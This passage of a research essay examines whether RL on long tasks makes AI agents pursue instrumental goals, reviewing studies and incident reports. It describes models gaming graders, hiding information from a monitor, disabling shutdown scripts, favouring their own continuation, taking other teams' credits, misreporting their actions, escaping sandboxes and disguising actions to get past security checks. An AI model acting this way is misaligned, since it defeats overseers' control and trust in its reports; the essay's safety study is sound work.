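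With a pass-or-fail reward, the variance can't exceed 1/4, but the signal shrinks as tasks get longer. *h1* (2025) analyzes tasks made of a chain of steps that must all succeed. For long chains, the signal-to-noise ratio for a single step, which *h1* defines as the square of the ratio in the table, is proportional to the agent's chance of completing the whole chain. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, this chance is 82% for 20 steps, 15% for 192 steps and practically zero for 3,840. The weaker signal gives developers another reason to avoid tasks far beyond what the agent can already do.

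*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) connects the noise to sudden surges in the size of the weight adjustments, after which training collapses, and finds that subtracting a group average doesn't reliably prevent this. The survey of credit assignment describes agents that settle into repetitive behavior because training can't distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. But recent models can finish tasks that take a person a work week, so developers must be managing the noise in longer training, or skills learned on shorter tasks must carry over to longer ones.

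All of this assumes that the agent takes the action in some attempts at a task but not in others. If it requests more quota in every attempt, or in none, training can't compare results with and without the request.

### How little information a long episode provides

Toby Ord makes the related argument that a pass-or-fail reward provides less information per token as episodes get longer (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits by the end. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole episode. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. Ord estimates that a software task that takes a person an hour and a half requires about a million tokens of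 output, so the reward would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token.

An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast adds that the amount of information an attempt provides depends on how often the agent succeeds. An attempt provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it provides about 0.08 bits, and at 1 in 100,000, about 0.0002 bits.

In the example with a million actions, ten-minute fixes provide at most 50,000 bits, while whole billing projects provide at most 260. Those 260 bits may seem too few to teach an agent much about quotas, backups and notes.

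Ord cautions against reading too much into such numbers, because they are upper limits on what a model could learn and don't measure how useful the information is. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Beren Millidge develops this point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps. Training a model to predict its own successful transcripts provides far more bits but works less well, because most of those bits concern incidental wording. Millidge concludes that reinforcement learning works when the required change is small and the model already succeeds some of the time, but that it couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

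Training can reinforce most of a coding agent's instrumental goals with only a small change to the model. A pretrained model can already request a quota or save a checkpoint, so reinforcement learning just has to make it do so more often. A few hundred informative episodes could be enough for that if the effect on the final reward is large, but probably not for the agent to discover an elaborate plan that nobody has described and that it almost never tries. Long training should therefore strengthen familiar forms of resource gathering and self-protection well before it produces new ones.

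Ord also suspects that reinforcement learning, which provides so little information, gives a model deep skill at the trained tasks but not the broad ability that comes from pretraining. If so, a habit that long coding projects strengthen may not spread far beyond coding.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

Developers can get more information from a long episode by rewarding partial progress. If they score each of the billing project's 20 pieces as pass or fail, they get up to 20 bits from each project. The effect on the quota request depends on how they use the scores.

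If developers add up the scores and credit each action with everything that follows it, the request still gets credit for the three days it saves. Training is also less noisy, because the first week's results no longer affect the credit for actions in the second. If developers treat each piece as a separate episode, the request gets no credit for those three days. A reader told only that a developer "rewards intermediate steps" can't tell which method it used.

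Some developers also train a second network to predict the final reward from the current situation. If its prediction rises when the agent gets more quota, training can credit the request immediately. But the second network also has to learn from long episodes, so the same noise affects it. Millidge reports that simpler methods currently outperform this approach for language models.

A third possibility is to have an overseer judge each step by how useful it seems for the future. An overseer who thinks careful engineers take backups will reward a backup immediately. Training can then strengthen option preservation in episodes of any length, even if no backup is ever needed. The grading instructions can therefore matter as much as episode length.

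### MONA, a test of shorter reward horizons

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers shorten the reward horizon and change little else. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with its own immediate reward, equivalent to a discount factor of γ = 0. To keep the agent useful on longer tasks, that reward can include an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing the actual consequences.

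MONA aims to prevent reward hacks that need at least two steps. Such a hack resembles an instrumental goal, because the first step is useful only for what it makes possible later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current situation and reward.

They compared the two methods in three environments.

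- **Writing tests and code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded it for tests that were correct, without checking whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned within about 500 training steps to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA it got lower scores on its own tests but did better on high-quality tests that the experimenters had held back.
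- **Judging loan applications.** The same model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision and cash flow matched it 70% of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best possible score without nationality was 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor failed to notice it. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.
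- **Blocking a camera.** In a four-by-four gridworld, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes. Each step cost 0.01 points.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the published runs of the camera game that trained a neural network. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, these figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

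Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between the two extremes in the camera game. Longer horizons made camera blocking more common. In a version with more boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon had to be before blocking appeared. This resembles a break-even length, since a behavior that takes more preparation needs a longer horizon. The agents in these comparisons used an exact planning method, so training noise did not affect the results.

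Shortening the horizon also removed a behavior the agent had already learned. When MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, the blocking disappeared in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent. The effect therefore can't come only from the agent failing to discover the behavior.

In the loan task, the experimenters replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. So a nominal one-step horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted training if the reward for that step depends on later outcomes.

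The other case shows that a delayed payoff within the reward horizon can fail to change behavior even when the agents have found it. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and they could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Ordinary training credited them for the whole series. The agents explored various ways to cooperate, some of them secret, and earned more when they did. But they always went back to bidding against each other, as they also did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the long episodes and the simultaneous training of two agents caused this.

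MONA's evidence shows the direction of the effect clearly, but its experiments were small. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the camera game is tiny. In the main comparison, the camera game's overseer also had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced that overseer with a learned model, the agent in the best run never blocked the camera but completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had hardly learned to do anything.

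### Shah's argument about a week or a month

Rohin Shah, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, uses the reward horizon to argue that training isn't likely to produce catastrophic goals. In an 80,000 Hours interview published on 2 June 2026, he says that developers won't do reinforcement learning on year-long attempts and expects "a week or a month at most". Interviewer Rob Wiblin's summary mentions only a week and dates the recording to 4 December 2025. Shah was speaking personally, not for Google.

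The argument is that the kind of goal training reinforces depends on the length of training. If rewards arrive within a week, training strengthens the goal of getting a high score by the end of the week, including by cheating. Shah thinks a goal that would lead an agent to try to take over the world would have to extend much further into the future. Shah accepts that training on short tasks might generalize to long ones, but doesn't think we should expect this by default.

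Shah's conclusion is compatible with the hypothesis about longer tasks. An agent that wants a high score after a week still has reasons to secure computing power and protect its work during that week. Shah also says that most convergent instrumental goals are a good idea whatever an agent's final goal is. If Shah means a week of running time, an agent that runs day and night at five times human speed would do 840 hours' worth of human work, or about five months of a person's full-time work. All five examples with invented thresholds would become worthwhile well within such an episode, since the longest threshold was about 23 hours.

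The limit of a week or a month is also a forecast, not a published setting. It is plausible for episodes that developers have to repeat many times, since a year-long episode would take a year to produce one result. But Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. Those actions may come from many separate transcripts, so an episode need not be one continuous session. An agent that seeks reward and treats its whole period of use as a single episode may also plan over a much longer time than any episode in its training.

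### Replies to Shah

One reply is that training on long tasks changes how an agent makes decisions overall. Today's models largely behave like the people they learned from because pretraining rewards imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards consequences, and longer episodes give an action's consequences more weight relative to how the action looks by itself. As developers devote more of their computing power to long, varied problems, agents should come to choose actions mainly for their results, and gaining power helps achieve most results. Competition would push developers in this direction because such agents are more useful.

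This argument is convincing about the direction of the incentive within an episode, and MONA's results support it. But it doesn't address Shah's point about the length of the goal, since an agent that cares only about the results of the next month is consistent with both arguments. It also assumes that training reliably detects useful consequences, and the auctions and the signal-to-noise model give reason to doubt that. The habit of choosing by results would also have to spread from the trained tasks to others, where Ord expects reinforcement learning to be weak.

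Carlsmith addresses the length of the goal in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith agrees with much of Shah's reasoning. Even with month-long episodes, no reward depends on what happens years afterwards. Training also penalizes an agent that gives up reward within the month for something later, though an agent that deliberately plays along to keep its goals avoids this penalty. Both points apply equally to five-minute episodes.

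Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An agent trained on month-long episodes gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so less has to change for it to pursue a distant goal. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition, which he can't justify, that such an agent is more likely than one trained on five-minute episodes to end up caring about the indefinite future.

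The signal-to-noise model gives another reason to think so. Suppose an agent spends one action per episode on something that helps only after the episode ends, and this lowers its score by 1 point. In a 20-action episode, the signal-to-noise ratio of this loss is 50, and training quickly removes the habit. In a 3,840-action episode, the ratio is 0.26, and training can hardly detect the loss. Diverting 100 actions in the longer episode would still be easy to detect, with a ratio of 26. Longer episodes thus weaken the penalty for small efforts toward later goals, although they don't reward such efforts.

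Carlsmith's other case involves short episodes. A company that wants an agent to maximize profit over a year can't wait a year for each reward, so it may reward actions that seem likely to lead to profit later. The agent might then come to care about long-term profit, or merely about the company's assessments. These assessments are less precise than real results. For example, they may not distinguish an agent that makes the company successful from one that also does a lot of harm.

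MONA uses the same kind of reward, but Farquhar and colleagues see it as a safety measure, because the agent gains nothing in training from plans the overseer doesn't understand. The two views are compatible, because MONA removes the training incentive for a hidden plan, while Carlsmith is concerned with what the agent may come to value when its rewards are always about the future. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA could still pursue multi-step hacks for other reasons.

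Shah concedes that habits from short tasks may carry over to long ones, which would be the most serious problem for any judgement based on episode length. An agent trained on ten-minute fixes might learn to remove whatever stands in the way of finishing. On a month-long project, this could mean getting around quotas and resisting shutdown, even though training never rewarded either over such a period. Pretraining makes this carryover easier, since the model has already learned from text how people pursue aims over years. But pretraining could equally well teach restraint, because the same text describes people who ask permission and stop when told to. Theory doesn't settle which of these carries over, so researchers would have to test it by giving longer tasks to agents trained on short ones.

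## Reading the evidence from agents on short tasks

Most published experiments on AI agents use tasks that take the agent from about a minute to a few hours, so there is far more evidence on the hypothesis's claim about short tasks than on its claim about long ones. If the claim about short tasks is right, training on them should make agents better at finding information and using tools, but do little to make them gather resources, keep fallbacks or protect their own operation.

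### Searching, checking and using tools

Agents can learn to search even when training doesn't directly reward searching. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to answer factual questions with up to ten tool calls per attempt, such as web searches. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, but the average number of tool calls still rose during training. On the hardest questions, which require four linked pieces of information, it was still rising after it had leveled off on the easier ones.

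The increase in searching depended heavily on the choice of questions. Zheng and colleagues removed every question that the untrained model could answer from memory in any of ten tries, so searching was useful on nearly all the rest. They also describe an attempt in which the agent found the right answer with its first search and then checked it against other sources. They give examples of this kind of checking but don't count how often it happened, so the evidence that training produced it is weaker than the evidence that training increased searching.

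Mathematics and coding show a similar trend. *SRPO* (2025) describes a model that rarely checked its own reasoning early in reinforcement learning, but rechecked, corrected itself and backtracked more often as training went on. It sometimes wrote code to verify its answer to a mathematical problem, a very simple form of tool competence.

However, rewarding correct answers doesn't always lead to more searching. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares how many different queries the agent makes under three training methods. The average rose to more than six with a method that teaches the model to recognize when its evidence is insufficient, but fell during training with the other two.

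Searching may also increase with the reward horizon. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), an agent trained over several rounds of answering and reflection used the search engine more often than an earlier agent trained on a single round. More rounds give an agent more chances to search, which may explain part of the difference. But the result agrees with the earlier calculation that information is more valuable when more choices remain, and it gives some reason to think that longer tasks also reward gathering information.

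### Gaming the score

The skills that help an agent solve a task also help it earn reward without solving the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some of the most direct evidence that training strengthens this kind of reward hacking, because it measures the same models before training, after they imitated example solutions, and after reinforcement learning. All three models had a higher rate of reward hacking at the end than before training. On programming problems outside the training tasks, the rate for a model specialized in coding rose from 4% to 41%.

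During training, the models learned to override the program that checked their answers. On the new problems, they instead wrote the expected results of the visible tests into their code. Training therefore seems to have strengthened a broad tendency to pass checks by any available means.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four training games with different loopholes. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to copy text that raised an automatic score, to overstate how likely their answers were to be correct, and to alter a score field that the environment left exposed. These habits carried over to other situations in limited ways, and several were harder to remove when models had learned them through reinforcement learning than through imitation. In some cases, a shortcut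 became more common while the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who looked only at the success rate would have missed the shortcut.

Shortcuts are attractive when they take less work than an honest solution. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on data and programming tasks with a limit of 15 minutes each. One task was to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 noticed a file that the grader used and copied the answers from it in two calls.

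Thaman then made the tasks harder without adding new shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 to 23 tool calls, and the hacking rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5, which had never hacked the standard tasks, hacked 1.2% of the harder ones. Simple precautions, such as keeping the agent away from the grader's files, cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without noticeably reducing the agents' success.

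A comparison of two related models suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to hacking. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after pretraining, hacked in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same pretrained model but learned through reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

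Thaman also linked up to seven tasks in a chain, and agents generally hacked more in longer chains. The largest increase came with the fifth task, the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself, and the rate leveled off after that. The inability to check the work may therefore matter more than the length of the chain.

Recent coding models still look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly every model tested tried to recover an existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on hard problems. Gui thinks the models learned this in training environments that leaked the answers, but the experiment tested only finished models, so it can't confirm this. Training a model to have a good character before reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models with such training still learned to hack when reinforcement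 learning on coding tasks rewarded it.

Most of these shortcuts are forbidden ways of pursuing two of the five goals, information and tool competence. An agent that copies a hidden answer file is gathering information, and one that rewrites a checking program is using its tools. Neither shortcut needs extra computing power or a longer period of operation. Reward hacking therefore fits the first half of the hypothesis, although it isn't the kind of competence developers want.

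### What a model says, what it does and what training changed

Evidence about the other three goals is harder to interpret, partly because many experiments only ask a model what it would do, which can differ a lot from what it does with tools. In *DelegationBench* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged proposed actions in 48 scenarios and chose to ask the user first in 47.5% of its judgments. When it carried out the same tasks itself, it ended only 4.2% of its attempts with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, but a reader who saw only the judgments would have expected a much more cautious agent.

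The same mismatch can occur within a single response. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while calling tools to retrieve and export the protected data. General promises aren't much more informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the promises never varied, they couldn't be used to predict which runs would break the rules.

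Even a reliable record of actions doesn't show what training strengthened. A model may resist shutdown because reinforcement learning rewarded resistance, because it learned to from text about people protecting themselves, or because the instructions were confusing. To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to test the same model before and after training, as in *Countdown-Code*. An ideal experiment would also give the model tools and cover all five goals, but no existing experiment does all of this.

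### OLMo-3 during reinforcement learning

He, Li and colleagues created InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether models trained by direct reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. Its 76 scenarios cover six kinds of behavior: avoiding shutdown, breaking into computers, self-copying, concealing unwanted actions, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. The model being tested describes how it would handle each scenario, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 1. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

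Two finished models from different developers usually differ in size, pretraining text and safety training as well as in the type of reinforcement learning, so any of these could explain a difference in their rates.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training and released. One checkpoint came after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Another came after direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. The other 14 came from the reinforcement learning stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

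The table shows six of the checkpoints. GPT-4o was the main judge, and the last column shows how often a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored an answer on the same side of 0.5 as GPT-4o did.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Instrumental rate | Judges' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference optimization | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
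| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 69.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe the result as an early rise followed by a fall to below the starting level. They measure from the rate after supervised fine-tuning, 25.0%, but much of the rise came from preference optimization, which had brought the rate to 38.2% by the time reinforcement learning began.

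The peak at step 200 is only six answers higher than that. Its confidence interval runs from 34% to 58%, and the rates at the checkpoints just before and after it were 34% and 38%. So there is little evidence that reinforcement learning ever raised the rate.

The later fall, between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, is clearer. Thirteen answers stopped being instrumental and three became so, and paired tests gave p-values of 0.03 or less. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same stages.

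However, the two judges agreed on only about 69% of answers overall, and the pattern of their agreement raises doubts about the scoring. In every row of the table, the instrumental rate and the agreement rate add up to between 100% and 103%. This would happen if the second judge labeled almost nothing instrumental, because it would then agree with GPT-4o only on answers that GPT-4o also labeled non-instrumental. The average difference between the judges' scores fits this explanation, since it exactly equals GPT-4o's average score both after supervised fine-tuning (0.303) and for the final model (0.224). The second judge apparently found very little instrumental behavior at any stage, so it doesn't seem to confirm the fall.

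A length limit may also have affected the result. Alparslan and colleagues cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, as it did for Zheng and colleagues, so the later checkpoints may have reached the limit more often before they reached a plan.

If the fall is real, it is consistent with the first half of the hypothesis. Alparslan and colleagues note that rewarding a correct mathematical or coding answer gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. Nothing can interrupt a model during a typical mathematics problem, and it has no quota to collect. But the experiment measured only what the model wrote, and none of the six categories deals directly with gathering money or computing power, so the study provides little evidence about resource accumulation.

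### Shortcuts in half-hour office tasks

The best evidence on agents' actions comes from *Instrumental Choices*, in which Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven tasks of the kind a company might hand to a remote assistant. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. They ran every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 168 runs per model. Each run was limited to 30 minutes of working time. Afterward, a program checked the state of the files and services to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account.

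The overall rate of 5.1% hides large differences between conditions. The next table shows how some of the changes affected it.

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official route | +15.7 percentage points |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 points |
| Describing success as critical | 0.0 points |
| Adding an existential threat to the critical stakes | −0.5 points |

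Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Those 37 were 43% of all the shortcuts in the experiment. When the official route was open, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always through that route, so they had little to gain from a shortcut. Telling agents that a great deal depended on success made no difference.

The cases were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three tasks accounted for 73 of the cases. In one, the shortcut was to take cloud credits from another team, and in another it was to override the controls that paused a software release for maintenance. In the third, a virtual machine was about to shut down, and the agent could tamper with the shutdown or forge the submission of its work. The 5.1% average therefore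 poorly predicts the rate for any particular model or task.

A review of the records found evidence of a deliberate, task-related shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In one run, a team was still 500 credits short after the official measures had been used. The model GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and described the incident as resolved. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported that the finance department had to approve a transfer, and left the task unfinished.

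GLM-5.1's transfer doesn't count as resource accumulation, because the model took exactly the amount that was missing. Taking 5,000 credits in case of later shortfalls would be better evidence of accumulation, but an agent has no reason to do that in a half-hour task.

The agents' own reports were sometimes misleading, so the scoring had to rely on the state of the machine. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that would have ended a computing job, then wrote that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception.

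In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks that had the most cases, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them to report obstacles and not break policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to record an obstacle and finish the task. Developers who don't reward honest reports of failure may therefore be unintentionally reinforcing shortcuts.

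### Resisting shutdown during a few math problems

The strongest evidence against the first half of the hypothesis concerns continuity. According to a description of a replication project by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. The models were working through a short series of math problems. Partway through, they received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models then disabled the shutdown script and continued.

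Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained this better than a wish to survive. The model had one instruction to finish the math problems and another that would stop it from doing so. In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight ahead and triggered the shutdown in only 7% of 1,000 runs without advance guidance. An instruction to allow the shutdown raised this to 84%. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority over the math, compliance reached 100%, and it stayed there even when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one.

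These figures count any other next action by the model, such as saving its answers or looking through the files, as a failure to comply, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade's own clearer instructions didn't eliminate resistance, which suggests that the exact wording matters a lot.

A variation on this experiment better distinguishes instrumental from intrinsic goals. The DeepMind researchers moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, and the model complied in all 1,000 runs. By then, staying on was no longer useful, much like the surplus keys in the chest game. We would expect this result from a model that stays on to finish its task, and it doesn't support the idea that the model values staying on for its own sake.

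### A preference without a task to finish

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, found signs of self-preservation where the model had no work to complete. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model chose between an AI system already in use and a proposed replacement. The replacement had a higher average score, by up to five percentage points. The model made the choice twice, once in the role of each system.

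A model whose recommendation depended only on the evidence would give the same one whether it played the current system or the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the current system when playing that system, but recommends switching when playing the replacement. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Models often cited the risks and costs of switching when playing the current system, but dismissed them when playing the replacement.

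The rate was generally lower when models reasoned for longer. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that reinforcement learning on short reasoning tasks builds a survival drive, but some models may also have recognized the test. When the researchers told a reasoning version of the model Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated, its rate fell from 33% to 20%.

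A low rate of refusing replacement isn't always a sign of good judgment. In a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to nearly every proposed replacement, including some that scored lower than it did, so it may simply defer to whichever model is proposed.

### Weighing the explanations

A drive to finish the task explains most of the tool-based evidence. It explains why agents try the official route first, why blocking that route has a large effect, and why agents comply fully once they have submitted the math answers. Reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks, so it could easily strengthen this drive.

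An agent that protects its operation because it still has something to do is an example of instrumental convergence, though people sometimes present this behavior as an alternative to it. People still disagree about how worrying the behavior is. On one view, a model that obeys a clear instruction to shut down may still recognize that staying on would help it finish its task, and more training on long tasks could give that consideration more weight. On the other view, a goal that a sentence in the instructions can override is much easier to control than one that persists across tasks. The experiments on short tasks so far are consistent with both views.

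Unclear instructions explain much of the shutdown result, and the effect of vague policies in *Instrumental Choices* fits this too, but unclear instructions can't explain everything. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found the most cases when they blocked the official route, even though the policy still forbade the shortcut. In 69 of the 83 confirmed cases across all conditions, the agent had opened the relevant policy or another document that set the limits before it acted, though this doesn't prove that the model understood what it opened.

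Imitation of text is a better explanation for the role-reversal experiment. A model's training data includes many arguments by people defending their jobs and stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model playing a system that faces replacement can produce similar arguments without having been rewarded for surviving. The effect of small wording changes supports this explanation. Describing the replacement as a competitor raised the rate for Qwen3-30B, while describing it as an updated version of the same model lowered it. However, the version without extended reasoning still had a rate of 32% when instructed to accept replacement, so its tendency to defend its role was hard to remove completely.

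Continuity can be useful even in such a short task because resisting shutdown takes little effort. The model can disable the script with one command, and if it doesn't, it loses its chance to submit any answers. The hypothesis was based on the assumption that threats are rare and protection is slow, but in the math test shutdown is certain and preventing it takes a few seconds, so the break-even length is close to zero.

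None of these experiments shows that training on short tasks strengthened continuity, because Palisade, Google DeepMind, and Migliarini and colleagues all tested finished models. The before-and-after evidence is much stronger for searching and for gaming the score. Researchers could test for an effect on continuity by training two copies of a model on the same ten-minute tasks and interrupting both, but letting only one copy prevent the interruptions with a single command. If that copy later resisted shutdown in new tasks more often than the other copy and the original model did, training would be the likely cause.

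## Reading the evidence from agents on long and open-ended tasks

If the second half of the hypothesis is right, we should see agents on long or open-ended tasks prepare for later stages by gathering resources they don't need yet, keeping fallbacks and protecting their own operation. There seem to be no controlled experiments that train some copies of a model on short tasks and others on long ones, then compare these habits. The evidence comes mainly from companies' incident reports and from tests in which an agent runs a simulated business.

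An agent that breaks a rule during a long task may be doing one of four things: taking access for the next step, storing resources for later, keeping options open, or protecting its operation. Only the last three would support the hypothesis about long tasks, because taking access for the next step is common on short tasks too. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took access rights to get past an immediate obstacle within half an hour.

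### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work alone for very long periods behaved when employees began using it. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs its commands. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

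In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules asked entrants to submit them on a public website. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. Earlier models had given up on that step.

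In another case, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was doing and openly told the user that the disguise was meant to get past the check.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can halt it. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions, the model followed them for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures for this improvement.

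The contest is useful evidence because earlier models met the same obstacle and behaved differently. The new model was more persistent, meaning that it made more attempts before giving up. If each attempt to get past an obstacle has a 2% chance of working, an agent that tries once gets past 2% of obstacles, while an equally skilled agent that tries up to 50 times gets past 64%. Training on long tasks could plausibly strengthen persistence, because an agent has time to spend an hour on an obstacle in a 32-hour project but not in a ten-minute fix. But the new model was also more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't test how much of the change came from longer training tasks.

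The memory training result suggests that some of the misconduct was due to forgetting. An agent that remembers its objective but has lost track of a restriction will look determined to break it. In the contest, the model also had two conflicting sets of instructions, much like the models in the short-task shutdown tests.

Both cases involve access for the next step. The incidents closest to resource accumulation are two that the new monitor missed when OpenAI replayed old runs. OpenAI considered all the missed incidents minor. In one, the model started a session with broader permissions than it needed. In the other, after a machine it had been using disappeared, it explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. Access that an agent doesn't need for its current step fits the definition of resource accumulation, but nothing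 indicates that the model was saving this access for later.

### Anthropic's incident reports

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At one action every 30 seconds, the pace assumed for the billing project, each run would contain about 1,200 to 4,100 actions.

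Anthropic considers the run by Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published malicious software in a public repository and used access from one of the affected systems to reach a security company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to register an account, so it looked for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free alternative. The model sought money for a single purchase that the next step required, so this doesn't count as accumulation.

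In other runs, models tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. An internal research model ended its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same run, though, it usually continued. Neither model was protecting its own operation. Across the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

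Anthropic attributes the behavior to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The models differed in how much they responded to new information. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

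Anthropic also looked for the cause in training. It found biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning transcripts, but this didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests the training tasks didn't directly reward it. This is one of the few checks on whether training strengthened a tendency behind an incident, but it covers only biased reasoning and leaves open whether training rewarded the recklessness.

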